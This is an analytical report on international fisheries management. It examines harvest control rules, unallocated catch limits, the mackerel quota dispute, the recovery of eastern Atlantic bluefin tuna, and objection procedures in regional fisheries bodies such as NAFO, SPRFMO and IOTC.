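Bigeye is difficult to manage because different fleets catch it at different ages. Longline boats in the tropics catch large bigeye and account for about 27 percent of the total catch. Purse seiners, which encircle whole schools with a net, take young bigeye along with skipjack. The first candidate procedures controlled only the tropical longline fleet. Under some targets, Soh and Scott report, simulated longline catches rose by 10 to 50 percent even as the fish available to those boats declined. Members then asked for designs that would control purse seiners too. All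 three bigeye targets could also leave yellowfin below the level members want.

The bigeye target gives scientists a fixed goal for designing candidate rules, which they lacked before. But it does not change any fleet's catch. Members have set a reference point under Article 6 without determining the action to take, so they will have to negotiate a response if the stock falls below the target.

In September 2026, IATTC members failed to adopt a joint plan for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack in the eastern Pacific. Boats often catch the three together, so the plan would have restricted fishing for all three if any one declined. De Augustinis describes the plan as the first of its kind. The fishery remains under the simpler interim rule from 2016.

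All three stocks were healthy at the time. IATTC's *Staff recommendations to the Commission* (2026) puts the risk of exceeding their target reference points at no more than 20 percent. Dave Gershman of the Pew Charitable Trusts, who observed the meeting, told De Augustinis that "you want to have these things in place when times are good". But a healthy stock gives members little reason to hurry. Pacific bluefin members had seen the stock fall to about 2 percent of its unfished level and then fished under strict catch limits for years, while the tropical fleets had not experienced a comparable decline.

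### A total without shares

A harvest control rule usually produces a single catch limit for the whole stock. If five states claim shares that add up to 130 percent, each can accept the limit, set its own quota according to its claim and say that it has followed the rule. Their combined quotas will then exceed the limit by 30 percent.

ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna body, set a total allowable catch (TAC) of 110,000 tonnes for yellowfin from 2012 but did not divide it among its members, so no member has an individual limit to break when catches exceed the total. Catches have often been between about 130,000 and 150,000 tonnes. Bylett (2026), in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*, reports that catches have exceeded the TAC for 12 years and that the November 2026 meeting again ended without agreed shares. Europêche, a European fishing industry group, complained that no common text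 circulated until the day before the meeting closed.

ICCAT members can agree on how to divide a catch when they have existing national limits to adjust. Bigeye already had such limits, and *More Tuna for Belize Under New Atlantic Agreement* (Mattu, 2026) reports that members gave Belize a larger allocation of it at the same meeting. Waiting may make agreement on yellowfin harder, because a new assessment is due in 2027, and if it leads to a lower TAC, members will have to decide how to share the cut.

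The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) adopted its skipjack rule in 2016, and the rule first set a limit of about 470,000 tonnes a year for 2018 to 2020. IOTC had not divided the limit among its members, and in 2018 fleets caught about 600,000 tonnes, nearly 30 percent more. Under the rule, the limit then rose to about 514,000 tonnes for 2021 to 2023, and catches again passed 600,000. The stock still stayed above its target, probably because enough young fish joined it to offset the extra catch. The next limit was about 629,000 tonnes, close to what the fleets had been catching.

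### Northeast Atlantic mackerel

The mackerel dispute shows how shares that once worked can fail when fish move. Quotas totalled 502,000 tonnes in 2007, within the range ICES had advised, but mackerel were already spreading northwest. According to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 in 2008, and the Faroe Islands' from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. Both had a reasonable claim to fish in their own waters, but the states that already held shares did not give up enough to accommodate them.

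The table compares ICES's advice with what followed. Where the advice was a range, the last column uses the top of it.

| Year | Advised catch (tonnes) | Sum of national quotas (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 527,000–572,000 | 885,000 | 877,420 | 53% |
| 2014 | 927,000–1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 1,401,766 | 39% |
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
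| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 1,046,702 | 32% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (estimate) | 31% |

Since 2010, catches have exceeded the advice by 39 percent on average. The lack of a formula does not explain this, because ICES based its 2010 advice on a harvest control rule and its advice for 2012 to 2015 on a management plan. In those years the fleets mostly caught what their governments allowed, which was more than ICES had advised.

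By 2025 ICES estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below its limit of 3.07 million. It advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70 percent below its previous advice. At that catch, the stock would have only a 50 percent chance of being above the limit in 2027. With no fishing, the risk of being below the limit would still be 39 percent.

Norway, the United Kingdom and the Faroe Islands reached a partial deal on sharing mackerel in June 2024, according to IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024). Iceland joined them in a new deal in December 2025. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) shows that the four set a TAC of 299,010 tonnes, 71 percent above ICES's advice. They took the figure from ICES's list of options, and it follows a sloping rule with no cut-off. ICES had advised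 a deeper cut because the stock was below its limit. The larger catch raised the risk that the stock would still be below its limit in 2027, from 50 to 57 percent.

The four states took 79.45 percent of this TAC for themselves, or about 237,600 tonnes. Russia then set its own quota at 67,548 tonnes. Together, these quotas total about 305,000 tonnes, more than the TAC, before any allowance for the European Union or Greenland.

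The other members of the northeast Atlantic's regional body responded by limiting Russia's catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that the measure took effect on 28 August. In a statement republished as Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026), the European Commission blames years of overfishing "particularly by the Russian Federation". ICES's figures do not support putting most of the blame on Russia, which took 9 percent of the catch in 2024, while Norway and the United Kingdom together took 53 percent.

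In September 2026 ICES doubled its mackerel catch advice, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026) notes that following this advice would still cut catches by 11 percent. This implies a 2026 catch of nearly 400,000 tonnes, over twice the 2026 advice and about a third more than the four states' TAC.

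*Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) quotes Ian Gatt, a Scottish industry leader, as saying that the improvement "vindicates the decision-making process" behind the higher TAC. ICES now estimates the stock at 3.2 million tonnes, but a year earlier it forecast only 2.78 million for 2026 even with no fishing. More fishing cannot have produced the difference, which must come from unexpectedly strong recruitment or an earlier underestimate. If the reference points have not changed, the stock is above its limit but still well below the 4.12 million tonnes at which ICES would stop reducing the fishing rate.

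The four states have also asked ICES to test new control rules for mackerel. Their request included simulations in which catches exceed the advice by 10, 20 and 30 percent every year. Testing for overshoots is sensible, but the average overshoot since 2010 has been more than 30 percent. ICES's *Joint request HCRs Atlantic mackerel* says that the results will not change its headline advice, because some of the governments that manage the stock did not join the request.

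Blue whiting has the same problem. Saving Seafood (2025) reports that a November 2025 meeting of the regional body ended without agreement on shares, although ICES had advised a 41 percent cut. MSC's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut* reports that the combined catch of mackerel, blue whiting and herring exceeded scientific advice by more than 5.8 million tonnes over eight years.

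### Whether to settle the total or the shares first

If members settle the total catch before dividing it, they can judge a rule by its effects on the stock, and no state can block the rule merely to gain a larger share. If WCPFC members had insisted on agreeing albacore shares first, they would probably still have no procedure. But the mackerel record suggests that a total without agreed shares may not restrain anyone, and the first large cut is a bad time to start negotiating shares.

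The western Pacific skipjack procedure offers a partial solution. It produces a multiplier that members apply to past levels of fishing: purse seine effort in 2012, pole-and-line effort in 2001–2004, and domestic catches in Indonesia and the Philippines in 2016–2018. A multiplier of 0.9 would set all three 10 percent below those levels, so members would not need to negotiate how to spread the cut among these fisheries.

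Basing shares on past catches favours established fleets, and Iceland would hardly have accepted a mackerel quota based on its catch in 2005. Default shares therefore need a revision date and agreed evidence for revising them, such as surveys of where the fish are. Members should keep the old shares in force while they negotiate new ones. Newcomers would still have a grievance, but the total catch would stay within the agreed limit.

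### Whether rules improve stocks

Tuna stocks are in better condition than they were when most of these bodies began work on rules. ISSF reports that 97 percent of the world's tuna catch came from stocks at healthy levels in January 2026, compared with 70 percent in 2011. A smaller share of the stocks themselves, 17 of 23, were at healthy levels, and the other six were at intermediate levels. FAO estimated in its 2025 review that 87 percent of major tuna stocks were at sustainable levels in 2021, compared with about 65 percent of all the marine stocks it assessed.

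ISSF attributes the improvement that began in 2011 partly to harvest strategies, alongside better data and stronger oversight. It is hard to give harvest strategies much of the credit, because most tuna procedures are less than five years old. The share of catch from healthy stocks also rose by ten percentage points in the ten months to January 2026, but this probably reflects new assessments of a few large stocks. ISSF's July evaluation found that 16 stocks met its standard for stock health but only nine stocks had fully implemented rules, so at least seven were healthy without fully implemented rules.

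Studies comparing many fisheries give stronger evidence, though mainly for management as a whole. In 2020 Ray Hilborn and colleagues examined stocks that supply about half of the world's marine catch. They found that abundance was rising on average where governments managed fishing intensively, while regions with weaker management had about three times the harvest rate and half the abundance. But countries with intensive management also tend to have more money, better data and working enforcement, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference adopting a rule would produce elsewhere.

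Michael Melnychuk and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect in 2021 by following 288 fisheries through time and estimating how each stock's condition changed after managers introduced a measure. Rebuilding plans had the largest effect on overfished stocks. Harvest control rules also helped, as did ratifying international fishing agreements. This design removes fixed differences between countries, but a government may adopt a rule just as it becomes willing to cut catches for other reasons. The ratification result suggests that this happened to some extent, since ratifying an agreement does not by itself reduce catches.

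Selection can also make strict rules look harmful in a simple comparison, because managers often adopt them after a stock has collapsed. World Tuna Day's *Global tuna fisheries* (2026) explains that FAO counts a stock as overfished if its spawning biomass is below 80 percent of BMSY. By that test, southern bluefin was still overfished in 2021, ten years after members adopted the Bali Procedure, even though the stock had doubled.

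For tunas and billfish, Maite Pons and colleagues found in 2017 that catch limits had the strongest effect on rebuilding, provided members enforced them. Pacific bluefin fits this finding. The stock passed its rebuilding target of 20 percent of the unfished level ahead of schedule, before either commission had adopted the new procedure. Members achieved this with negotiated catch limits and a simpler rule tied to the chance of rebuilding.

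In 2010 Sarika Cullis-Suzuki and Daniel Pauly scored regional bodies at an average of 57 percent for their rules on paper and 49 percent for the condition of their stocks and related results. Those scores predate nearly every procedure in the table above, so they provide little evidence of how well those procedures work. They do show that adopting the right provisions was already easier than getting results.

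Stock health is therefore a weak test of whether a rule works. Indian Ocean skipjack did well while fleets ignored the limit, and mackerel declined under a plan that its managers did not follow. A better test is whether catches follow the rule when it requires a cut, but there are few such cases so far. Fishing for western Pacific skipjack in 2024 stayed within what the procedure allowed, but the stock was near its target and the fleets did not have to give up much. For Pacific saury, members accepted the full cut in the first year and only half of it in the second.

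The evidence for enforced catch limits is stronger than the evidence for any formula for setting them. A formula should still help by making cuts faster and harder to bargain away, but nobody has yet measured that effect separately for a shared stock. Pacific bluefin may eventually make that possible, because the governments managing it have already cut catches without a tested procedure. If the stock declines after 2027, scientists will be able to compare how quickly the same governments act with a tested procedure in place.

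## When members override the scientists: eastern Atlantic bluefin tuna

Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean bluefin tuna also recovered before managers had a tested procedure. In 2007, fleets caught about four times what scientists at ICCAT, which manages the stock, had advised. ICCAT's members cut the catch limit by more than half over the next three years. In 2022 they adopted a procedure that requires them to follow a formula.

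### Advice, limits and catches, 2006 to 2010

Much of the extra catch went to tuna farms. Purse seiners caught bluefin alive as the fish gathered to spawn, and tugs towed them in cages to the farms, which fattened them for export, mainly to Japan. ICCAT's *Report of the 2008 Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Stock Assessment Session* (2008) traces the growth of this trade from 200 tonnes of caged fish in 1997 to at least 20,000 tonnes a year from 2003. Companies bought new vessels to supply the farms, and the fleet spread until bluefin had no refuge in the Mediterranean during the spawning season.

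In November 2006 members adopted a 15-year recovery plan meant to give the stock a better than even chance of returning to BMSY. Scientists had advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes, but the plan initially allowed 29,500. A year later the scientists told members that the plan had about a 50 percent chance of success if recruitment held up and every fleet obeyed every rule, which they thought unlikely.

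The catches in the table are the current estimates in ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)*.

| Year | Scientific advice (tonnes) | Agreed limit (tonnes) | Estimated catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Limit set in 2002, before the 15,000-tonne advice | 32,000 | 50,002 |
| 2007 | 15,000 | 29,500 | 61,001 |
| 2008 | 15,000 | 28,500 | 24,463 |
| 2009 | 15,000 or less | 22,000 | 19,820 |
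| 2010 | 15,000 or less | 13,500 | 11,340 |

The estimates for 2006 and 2007 include 18,343 and 28,234 tonnes, respectively, that scientists added for unreported fish. Without these additions, the estimates were close to the limit in both years. Scientists added nothing from 2008 onwards, so some of the apparent 60 percent fall that year may come from the change in method. Without the additions, the fall is 25 percent. In 2013, Antonius Gagern and colleagues compared trade records with reported catches and found signs that under-reporting continued after 2008.

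Scientists can use trade records to estimate unreported catches, but only roughly. Farmed tuna gain weight in the cages, so scientists have to calculate the weight at capture from the exported weight. If the fish gained 25 percent, 1,000 tonnes of exports came from 800 tonnes of wild fish. If they gained 14.5 percent, the same exports came from 873 tonnes. Using both assumptions, ICCAT estimated that members had under-reported by 1,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year between 2004 and 2006. That comparison covered exports to Japan and the United States and left out any tuna eaten around the Mediterranean.

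Members also failed to supply the data needed to judge their own plan. When scientists met in June 2008 to assess its first year, only Japan, Croatia and Turkey had reported their 2007 catches, which came to 3,816 tonnes. The scientists wrote to the commission's chairman that they could not evaluate the plan.

### The 2008 review and the proposed trade ban

ICCAT had asked three outsiders to review its performance: Glenn Hurry, who ran Australia's fisheries authority, the Japanese law professor Moritaka Hayashi and the Canadian scientist Jean-Jacques Maguire. Their 2008 report called the management of eastern bluefin an "international disgrace" (WWF statement, quoted in Pick-upau 2008). ENN's *Collapsing fishery gets tuna commission a blast from own review* quotes their conclusion that the world "deserves better performance from ICCAT". They recommended suspending the fishery until members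 could show that they controlled it.

When members met in Marrakech that November, their scientists had just found that fishing mortality was more than three times the sustainable level, according to World Fishing. Members set a limit of 22,000 tonnes for 2009. EUbusiness (2008) correctly described this as an "immediate and significant reduction in fishing pressure", but Scoop's *Failure to Act Will Push Bluefin Tuna Fishery to Extinction Says IUCN* pointed out that the limit was still almost 50 percent above the scientists' advice.

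At the same meeting, members followed the scientific advice for the separate western Atlantic stock and cut its limit from 2,100 to 1,900 tonnes, as Tag-A-Giant (2008) noted. The western fishery was much smaller, involved few countries and supplied no farms, which probably made agreement easier.

Monaco then tried to move the decision to another treaty. In October 2009 it proposed listing Atlantic bluefin in Appendix I of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. A listing would have banned international commercial trade in the fish and closed the main market, Japan, which bought most of the catch. That month, ICCAT's scientists compared the stock with the CITES criteria and concluded that it had very probably fallen below 15 percent of its unfished size. Most members of an FAO expert panel thought the stock qualified for listing.

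At ICCAT's November 2009 meeting, four months before the CITES vote, members cut the planned 2010 catch limit from 19,950 tonnes to 13,500. They also shortened the purse-seine season and agreed to suspend the whole fishery in 2011 if the next assessment found a "serious threat of fishery collapse".

The trade ban failed in Doha on 18 March 2010. Monaco's proposal won 20 votes, with 68 against and 30 abstentions, and a European Union version that would have delayed the ban lost by 72 votes to 43. Japan and other opponents argued that ICCAT was the right body to manage tuna. That November ICCAT lowered the catch limit again, to 12,900 tonnes for 2011.

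### Whether a rule would have held

Until the end of 2009, nothing obliged members to act on the scientists' findings. The recovery plan had a goal and a schedule of catch limits, but no biomass limit and no agreed response if the stock kept falling. The European Union and Japan had joined the Fish Stocks Agreement by 2006, so Article 6 already required them to help set a limit and decide what action to take. Turkey and Libya, which also had bluefin fleets, had not joined.

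The 2009 clause called for suspending the fishery if there was a "serious threat", but it didn't define the threat with a number. Scientists would have had to decide what the phrase meant at the point when their answer could close the fishery. Their 2010 assessment did not lead to a suspension. If members had agreed on a biomass level beforehand, scientists would only have had to estimate whether the stock was below it, and members would have had less to argue about.

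If a harvest control rule had set the catch limit in 2007, fleets would probably still have exceeded it. WWF's *Race for the last bluefin* estimated that the Mediterranean purse-seine fleet could catch double the annual limit for all types of gear. In 2007 those vessels took an estimated 48,994 tonnes, 66 percent more than that limit. If a rule had lowered the limit to 15,000 tonnes, owners would have had even more idle capacity to pay for and the same opportunity to hide fish. Bylett reports that fleets have exceeded the limit for Atlantic yellowfin for 12 years, which shows how little an unenforced limit restrains them.

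By 2009 reported catches were below the limit, which suggests that the limit was starting to restrain the fleet. A rule that kept the limit within the scientific advice would have cut that year's catch by at least another 4,800 tonnes, or about a quarter. Members did not bring the limit within the advice until 2010, although they had first received it in 2006.

A rule for a fleet like this one therefore needs to control the number of vessels as well as the catch. It should also tighten when members do not report their catches, because those who filed no reports in 2008 faced no automatic cut.

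### Why the stock recovered

Later assessments found that the spawning stock was growing, and members began raising the limit in 2015. The second independent review, in 2016, found that management had improved, particularly for eastern bluefin, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks* (2016). In 2024 fleets reported catching 39,426 tonnes, below the limit of 40,570.

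Scientists are more confident that the stock has grown than they are about its size. ICCAT gives no estimate of the stock's MSY. It puts recent fishing mortality at 81 percent of the proxy for FMSY, but the estimate ranges from 48 to 162 percent, so overfishing is possible even on the official figures.

*Lower limits* fit the timing of the change. Catches fell sharply between 2007 and 2011, and eastern bluefin mature at four or five years old, about half the age assumed for western fish, so fish spared in those years could soon spawn. But members had set limits for years without controlling the catch, so lower limits alone cannot explain the change.

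From 2008 each consignment of bluefin needed a catch document that followed it from the vessel through the farm to the buyer. Members also put observers on purse seiners and at farms, and scrapped or laid up part of the fleet. The Mediterranean purse-seine catch fell from 13,540 tonnes in 2008 to 4,986 in 2010. These controls made the lower catch limits effective, so both deserve credit.

The threatened trade ban would have worked by changing what members were willing to accept. It cannot explain the first fall in catches, which came before Monaco's proposal, but it is the most plausible reason why members, a year after setting the 2010 limit, cut it by a further 6,450 tonnes. They then kept the limit below 14,000 tonnes until 2014, long after the vote. Either the fear of a second proposal lasted, or members had by then accepted the scientists' case.

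Scientists identified the 2003 year class, the fish born that year, as unusually large. These fish were spawned before any of the cuts, so their number was not a result of management, though their survival partly was. The recovery plan raised the minimum size for most of the fishery to 30 kilograms, roughly the size at which half of eastern bluefin are mature, and the 2003 fish were reaching that size as the rule took effect. If fleets had continued to take 50,000 tonnes or more a year, they would probably have caught many of these fish before they had spawned more than once or twice.

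We cannot tell from the evidence how much each cause contributed to the recovery. The new size limit, the catch documents, the observers and the deepest cuts were all introduced within about four years, and there was no comparable stock without them. The measures also disrupted the data, because when crews stop landing small fish, their catch rates no longer measure the same part of the stock. Scientists had to split the Spanish catch-rate series for this kind of reason. They also split the Japanese longline series between 2009 and 2010, in the middle of the period they most wanted to measure.

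The record supports a narrower conclusion, that the recovery needed a real reduction in the number of fish killed and that good recruitment made it faster. A lower limit had already failed without enforcement, and if the catch had not fallen, a large brood would probably have supplied the farms for a few more years.

### The procedure adopted in 2022

Members chose a procedure called BR after simulation tests on 48 models of the two bluefin stocks. When it adopted the procedure, the commission recalled that it "often had difficulties" in setting limits from scientific advice (ICCAT, 2022). Members must now adopt the procedure's result every three years unless scientists identify exceptional circumstances.

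The procedure does not need an estimate of total biomass or a full catch history, which makes it less vulnerable to the misreporting of the 2000s. For the eastern area it uses five indices: two aerial surveys, a survey of larvae in the Mediterranean, the catches of Moroccan and Portuguese fixed traps, and Japanese longline catch rates. Scientists scale each index to average 1 over a past period when it was fairly stable, combine them and take a three-year average. The formula is

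eastern limit = 35,032 × rate factor × (current index / 2017 index),

where 35,032 tonnes was the 2020 catch. If the combined index falls below 1, the formula also multiplies the result by the index, which has the effect of a sloping rule.

The rate factor rises on a fixed schedule, from 1.235 in 2023 to 1.847 in 2026, so the formula allows about 50% more catch for the same index value. Judging from the catch limits the formula produced, the combined index appears to have been lower in the second round than in the first, and the higher limit seems to result from the schedule. The simulations included this schedule, so the increase is not a mistake, but it is not evidence that the stock grew.

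The procedure then takes the square root of the proportional change, so if the formula would halve the catch limit, the limit falls by 29 percent. A cap then restricts increases to 20 percent and cuts to 35 percent, or 10 percent in the first round. Unlike ICES's stability clauses, both provisions still apply when the stock is low.

Members accepted a risk of up to 15 percent that either stock would fall below its limit, three times the 5 percent that ICES uses. The tests measured this risk only from the eleventh year onwards. The biomass limit, 40 percent of BMSY, was used to choose the procedure but is not in its formula, so a stock falling below the limit does not trigger a closure.

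### The first renewal

The first round set the eastern limit at 40,570 tonnes a year for 2023 to 2025 and left the western limit at 2,726. For 2026 to 2028, the procedure gave 48,403 tonnes in the east, up 19 percent, and 2,568 in the west, down 6 percent.

Before members could vote, scientists compared the DNA of about 9,000 adult bluefin from the western fishery with that of about 4,000 larvae from the Gulf of Mexico. They found 56 parent-offspring pairs, which implied a larger western stock than most of their models had assumed. The scientists disagreed over whether this was exceptional (ICCAT 2025). Some said it wasn't, because the estimate lay within the range of the tests, while others said it was, because it changed their view of the stock and affected how well the procedure performed. Unable to agree, they gave members a second set of limits from a version of the procedure retuned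 to the new data.

| Area | Adopted procedure (tonnes) | Retuned version (tonnes) | Limit members set (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 48,403 | 45,191 | 48,403 |
| West | 2,568 | 2,963 | 3,081.6 |

Members chose the higher figure in the east and exceeded both figures in the west. Europêche's *ICCAT* (2025) shows the pressure on the eastern total, reporting that members admitted Mauritania, Namibia, Panama and Senegal to the fishery and that the European Union gave up part of its share to make room for them.

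The western limit is exactly 120 percent of the management procedure's result. The rules on exceptional circumstances allow catches to reach that level before scientists must consider changing their advice, and the measure that sets the limit cites this allowance (ICCAT, 2025). Members had created the margin to allow for catches that exceeded the limit, but then used it to raise the limit itself. ICCAT's press release nevertheless described both limits as "based on the current management procedure" (ICCAT, 2025).

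The extra 514 tonnes will probably do little harm to a western stock that may be larger than scientists had thought, but the increase damages the procedure. One Angler's Voyage's *ICCAT Increases Western Atlantic Bluefin Quota, to Mixed Reviews* (2025) quotes a complaint from Harveststrategies.org, a site backed by conservation groups, that scientists revised the procedure before deciding whether circumstances were exceptional. That gave members two scientific answers to bargain over, and they debated ten formal proposals. They followed the procedure where it allowed a larger catch but agreed on a 13 percent increase where it called for a small cut.

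The tolerance came under pressure within weeks, when the United States told ICCAT in January 2026 that it would stop counting recreational catches against its bluefin quota. Canada, the European Union and Japan objected that the procedure's tests had counted every fish killed (ICCAT, *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches*, 2026). Japan put the 2024 American recreational catch at 451 tonnes. If anglers took that much again and every member used its full western quota, the catch would be about 38 percent above the procedure's result.

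The 2025 measure treats any western catch above 3,081.6 tonnes as exceptional. It also requires members to set the limits for 2029 to 2031 "strictly in accordance" with the procedure, which they may revise in 2028.

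## Objections and opt-outs

ICCAT's members agreed together to exceed their procedure's result for western bluefin. In many regional fisheries bodies, including ICCAT, a member can also act alone, using an objection procedure to declare itself not bound by a measure that the others have adopted. *Provisions for nullification of conservation and management measures in RFMO objection procedures* (Schatz, 2024) lists 16 bodies that manage stocks under the Fish Stocks Agreement, and nine of them have such a procedure.

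### How an objection works

The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) has one of the simplest versions:

1. Members adopt a measure by a two-thirds majority of those voting.
2. Any member then has 120 days to object. It may do so even if it voted for the measure, and it need not give a reason.
3. The first objection gives the other members a further 60 days to object, and the measure cannot take effect in the meantime.
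4. After that, the measure binds everyone except the objectors. If more than a third of all members have objected, it binds nobody.

When one state objects to a cut, the extra 60 days give other governments a chance to opt out too, because their fleets would lose fish and customers to the exempt fleet. Schatz points out that this can lead to a series of objections, even from members that voted for the measure.

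An objector can withdraw its objection at any time. Until then, any earlier measure on the same subject still applies to it, according to FAO legal advice summarised in IOTC (2026). A state that objects to a cut therefore usually keeps its old limit, but it has no limit if there was no earlier measure.

The procedure is also slow. The first period for objections ranges from 50 days in the Northeast Atlantic to six months at ICCAT. At IOTC, members that agree on a cut in May might not know until November whom it binds, which fits badly with Article 6's duty to act "without delay".

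### Why states wanted a way out

Fishing states were reluctant to join a body whose majority could cut their catch against their will. Objection procedures made majority voting possible by reassuring them. Of the 16 bodies, eight require consensus and eight can vote. Seven of the eight that can vote have an objection procedure, and the other, the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, lets a member ask a panel to review a decision.

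Objection procedures let a majority adopt a strict measure without weakening it to satisfy the most reluctant member, and the measure then binds every member that does not object. But the state most likely to object is the one whose fleet the measure was meant to restrain.

The original reason for the procedure has also weakened. States that have joined the Fish Stocks Agreement must join the relevant regional body or apply its measures if they want to fish, so they can no longer credibly threaten to stay outside. Schatz reports that most legal scholars and independent reviewers now think unrestricted objections undermine regional bodies.

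### The turbot dispute

Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, bringing trawler fleets that fished off Newfoundland outside Canada's fishing zone. Over the next few years the Community repeatedly objected to its NAFO quotas and set much higher ones for itself. NAFO had banned fishing for northern cod outside the zone, but the Community did not accept the ban until 1992.

As the cod disappeared, Spanish trawlers turned to Greenland halibut, which Canadians call turbot. NAFO set its first total allowable catch (TAC) for the stock, 27,000 tonnes, for 1995. In a close vote, members gave Canada 16,300 tonnes and the European Union 3,400, although EU vessels had recently been taking most of the catch. The EU objected and set its own quota at 18,630 tonnes. If the EU had caught that much and every other member had used its full quota, the catch would have been about 42,200 tonnes,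 56 percent above the TAC.

The EU had followed NAFO's rules, so Canada could not challenge the quota within NAFO. On 9 March 1995 Canadian officers chased the Spanish trawler *Estai* on the high seas, fired warning shots, boarded it and took it to St John's. Normally only the state whose flag a vessel flies may arrest it on the high seas. Canada accused the crew of using a net with illegally small mesh. Spain sued Canada at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction because Canada had excluded such disputes ten months before the seizure.

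Canada and the EU settled in April 1995. Canada dropped the charges and gave up part of its quota, and both agreed to place an observer on every vessel fishing in NAFO's area. For 1996 the EU received about 11,000 tonnes, more than three times the quota it had objected to. The EU had gained by objecting, and Canada had arguably gained from the seizure too, since it won much tighter controls on foreign fleets.

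NAFO's members agreed to reform their treaty in 2007, but the changes took effect only in 2017. Adopting a measure now requires a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one. An objector must explain its reasons and say what it will do instead. The objector or the commission can refer the dispute to a panel, whose decision is not binding. Members of the Northeast Atlantic body agreed to similar duties to explain and offer alternatives in 2004, and ICCAT's members did so in 2019. Neither amendment was in force when Schatz wrote in 2024.

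### Review panels in the South Pacific

The treaty of SPRFMO, the South Pacific's regional body, has had stricter rules from the start. A member has 60 days to object, and may do so only on the grounds that the measure unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with SPRFMO's treaty, the Law of the Sea Convention or the Fish Stocks Agreement. The objector must also adopt an alternative measure that is "equivalent in effect". A panel then has 45 days to judge the grounds and the alternative. The objector chooses one panellist, the commission's chair chooses another, and the two sides agree on a third. If the objector loses on every point, the original measure becomes binding on it.

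Panels have decided three cases, all about shares of the Chilean jack mackerel catch.

| Case | TAC (tonnes) | Objector's quota (tonnes) | Quota it wanted (tonnes) | Quota after the panel's findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2013 | 360,000 | 0 | 19,944 | Only fish that other members left uncaught |
| Ecuador, 2018 | 517,582 | 1,377 | 6,500 | 1,377 tonnes |
| Russia, 2023 | 981,833 | 32,649 | 35,452 | Up to 33,974 tonnes |

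SPRFMO adopted its first TAC for jack mackerel in 2013. The spawning stock had fallen to about 3 percent of its unfished level by the end of 2010. Members divided the TAC in proportion to their 2010 catches. Russia had reported 41,315 tonnes for that year, all from one ship, the *Lafayette*, but French inspectors had found no fishing gear on board, and Peruvian vessels had transferred 31,275 tonnes of fish to it. The commission did not count the Russian figure, so Russia received no quota.

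The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013) accepted that the commission had needed to act quickly, but found no convincing reason to give nothing to a state with a long history in the fishery and ruled that this was unjustifiable discrimination. It also rejected the quota of 19,944 tonnes that Russia had set for itself. Russia had promised to stop fishing when the total catch reached 360,000 tonnes, but until then its vessels could have taken fish that other members were counting on. The panel instead allowed Russia to fish only once other members were unlikely to use the whole TAC, and only until the TAC was reached. Russia agreed to comply, according to SPRFMO's *Russian Federation accepts Recommendations* (2013). Reported catches that year were 353,123 tonnes, within the TAC.

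In 2018, Ecuador argued that 1,377 tonnes was too little to support even one vessel, and that the commission had disadvantaged a developing country without a high-seas fleet by considering only past catches. It proposed to take the extra fish from a "reserve" of 58,418 tonnes, the difference between the total allowable catch and a higher limit for the whole stock.

The SPRFMO Review Panel rejected every point Ecuador raised (*Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel*, 2018). It noted that Ecuador had received its first quota in 2015 without any high-seas catch history, so members must have considered other factors. The "reserve" was an allowance for fishing in Peru's and Ecuador's own waters, which the TAC did not cover, and using it on the high seas could have raised the total catch. But the panel warned that a continued failure to increase Ecuador's share might eventually become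 discriminatory, and suggested ways to help. By 2022 Ecuador had a quota of 11,374 tonnes, which also covered its own waters. It transferred nearly all of this to other members and caught 5 tonnes.

Russia objected in 2023 after SPRFMO members voted 13 to 3 to divide the catch for ten years, with a larger share for Chile and small quotas for three newcomers. Russia's share fell from 3.28 to 3.02 percent. The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023) rejected Russia's claim that members could not reduce its share without its consent. But the panel found that five days of negotiation had been too hurried for a ten-year decision, and that members had paid too little attention to the concerns of states that actually fished. It allowed Russia an extra 1,325 tonnes, about 0.1 percent of the TAC, and confirmed that the TAC still bound Russia.

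Each case ended within twelve weeks of the objection, and no objector gained the right to push the total catch above the TAC. Under NAFO's old rules, the EU had claimed an extra 15,230 tonnes on top of a much smaller TAC. The South Pacific design is clearly better, but it has not been tested in the hardest kind of dispute, because all three objectors sought a larger share of the TAC without disputing its size. The stock was also growing for most of this period, so members could make concessions to one state without painful cuts for the others.

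The panels also have no power over a state that fishes in its own waters and has not accepted the measure there. Catches across the whole stock exceeded the agreed limit by 6.6 percent in 2022. Some members attributed the excess to Peru and said it was the fourth such year in a row. Peru did not need to object, because the limit was only a recommendation in its waters.

### Objections in the Indian Ocean

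IOTC has none of the South Pacific's restrictions on objections, and its members object often. In June 2021 they agreed to limit the yellowfin catch to 401,000 tonnes. Saving Seafood (2021) reported within weeks that six members planned to object. IOTC's later review lists India, Iran, Madagascar, Oman and Somalia as objectors. As a result, three sets of yellowfin rules applied in the same ocean. India had also objected to the 2019 measure, so it remained under the 2018 version. The other four objectors remained under the 2019 measure, and the 2021 measure bound the members that had not objected.

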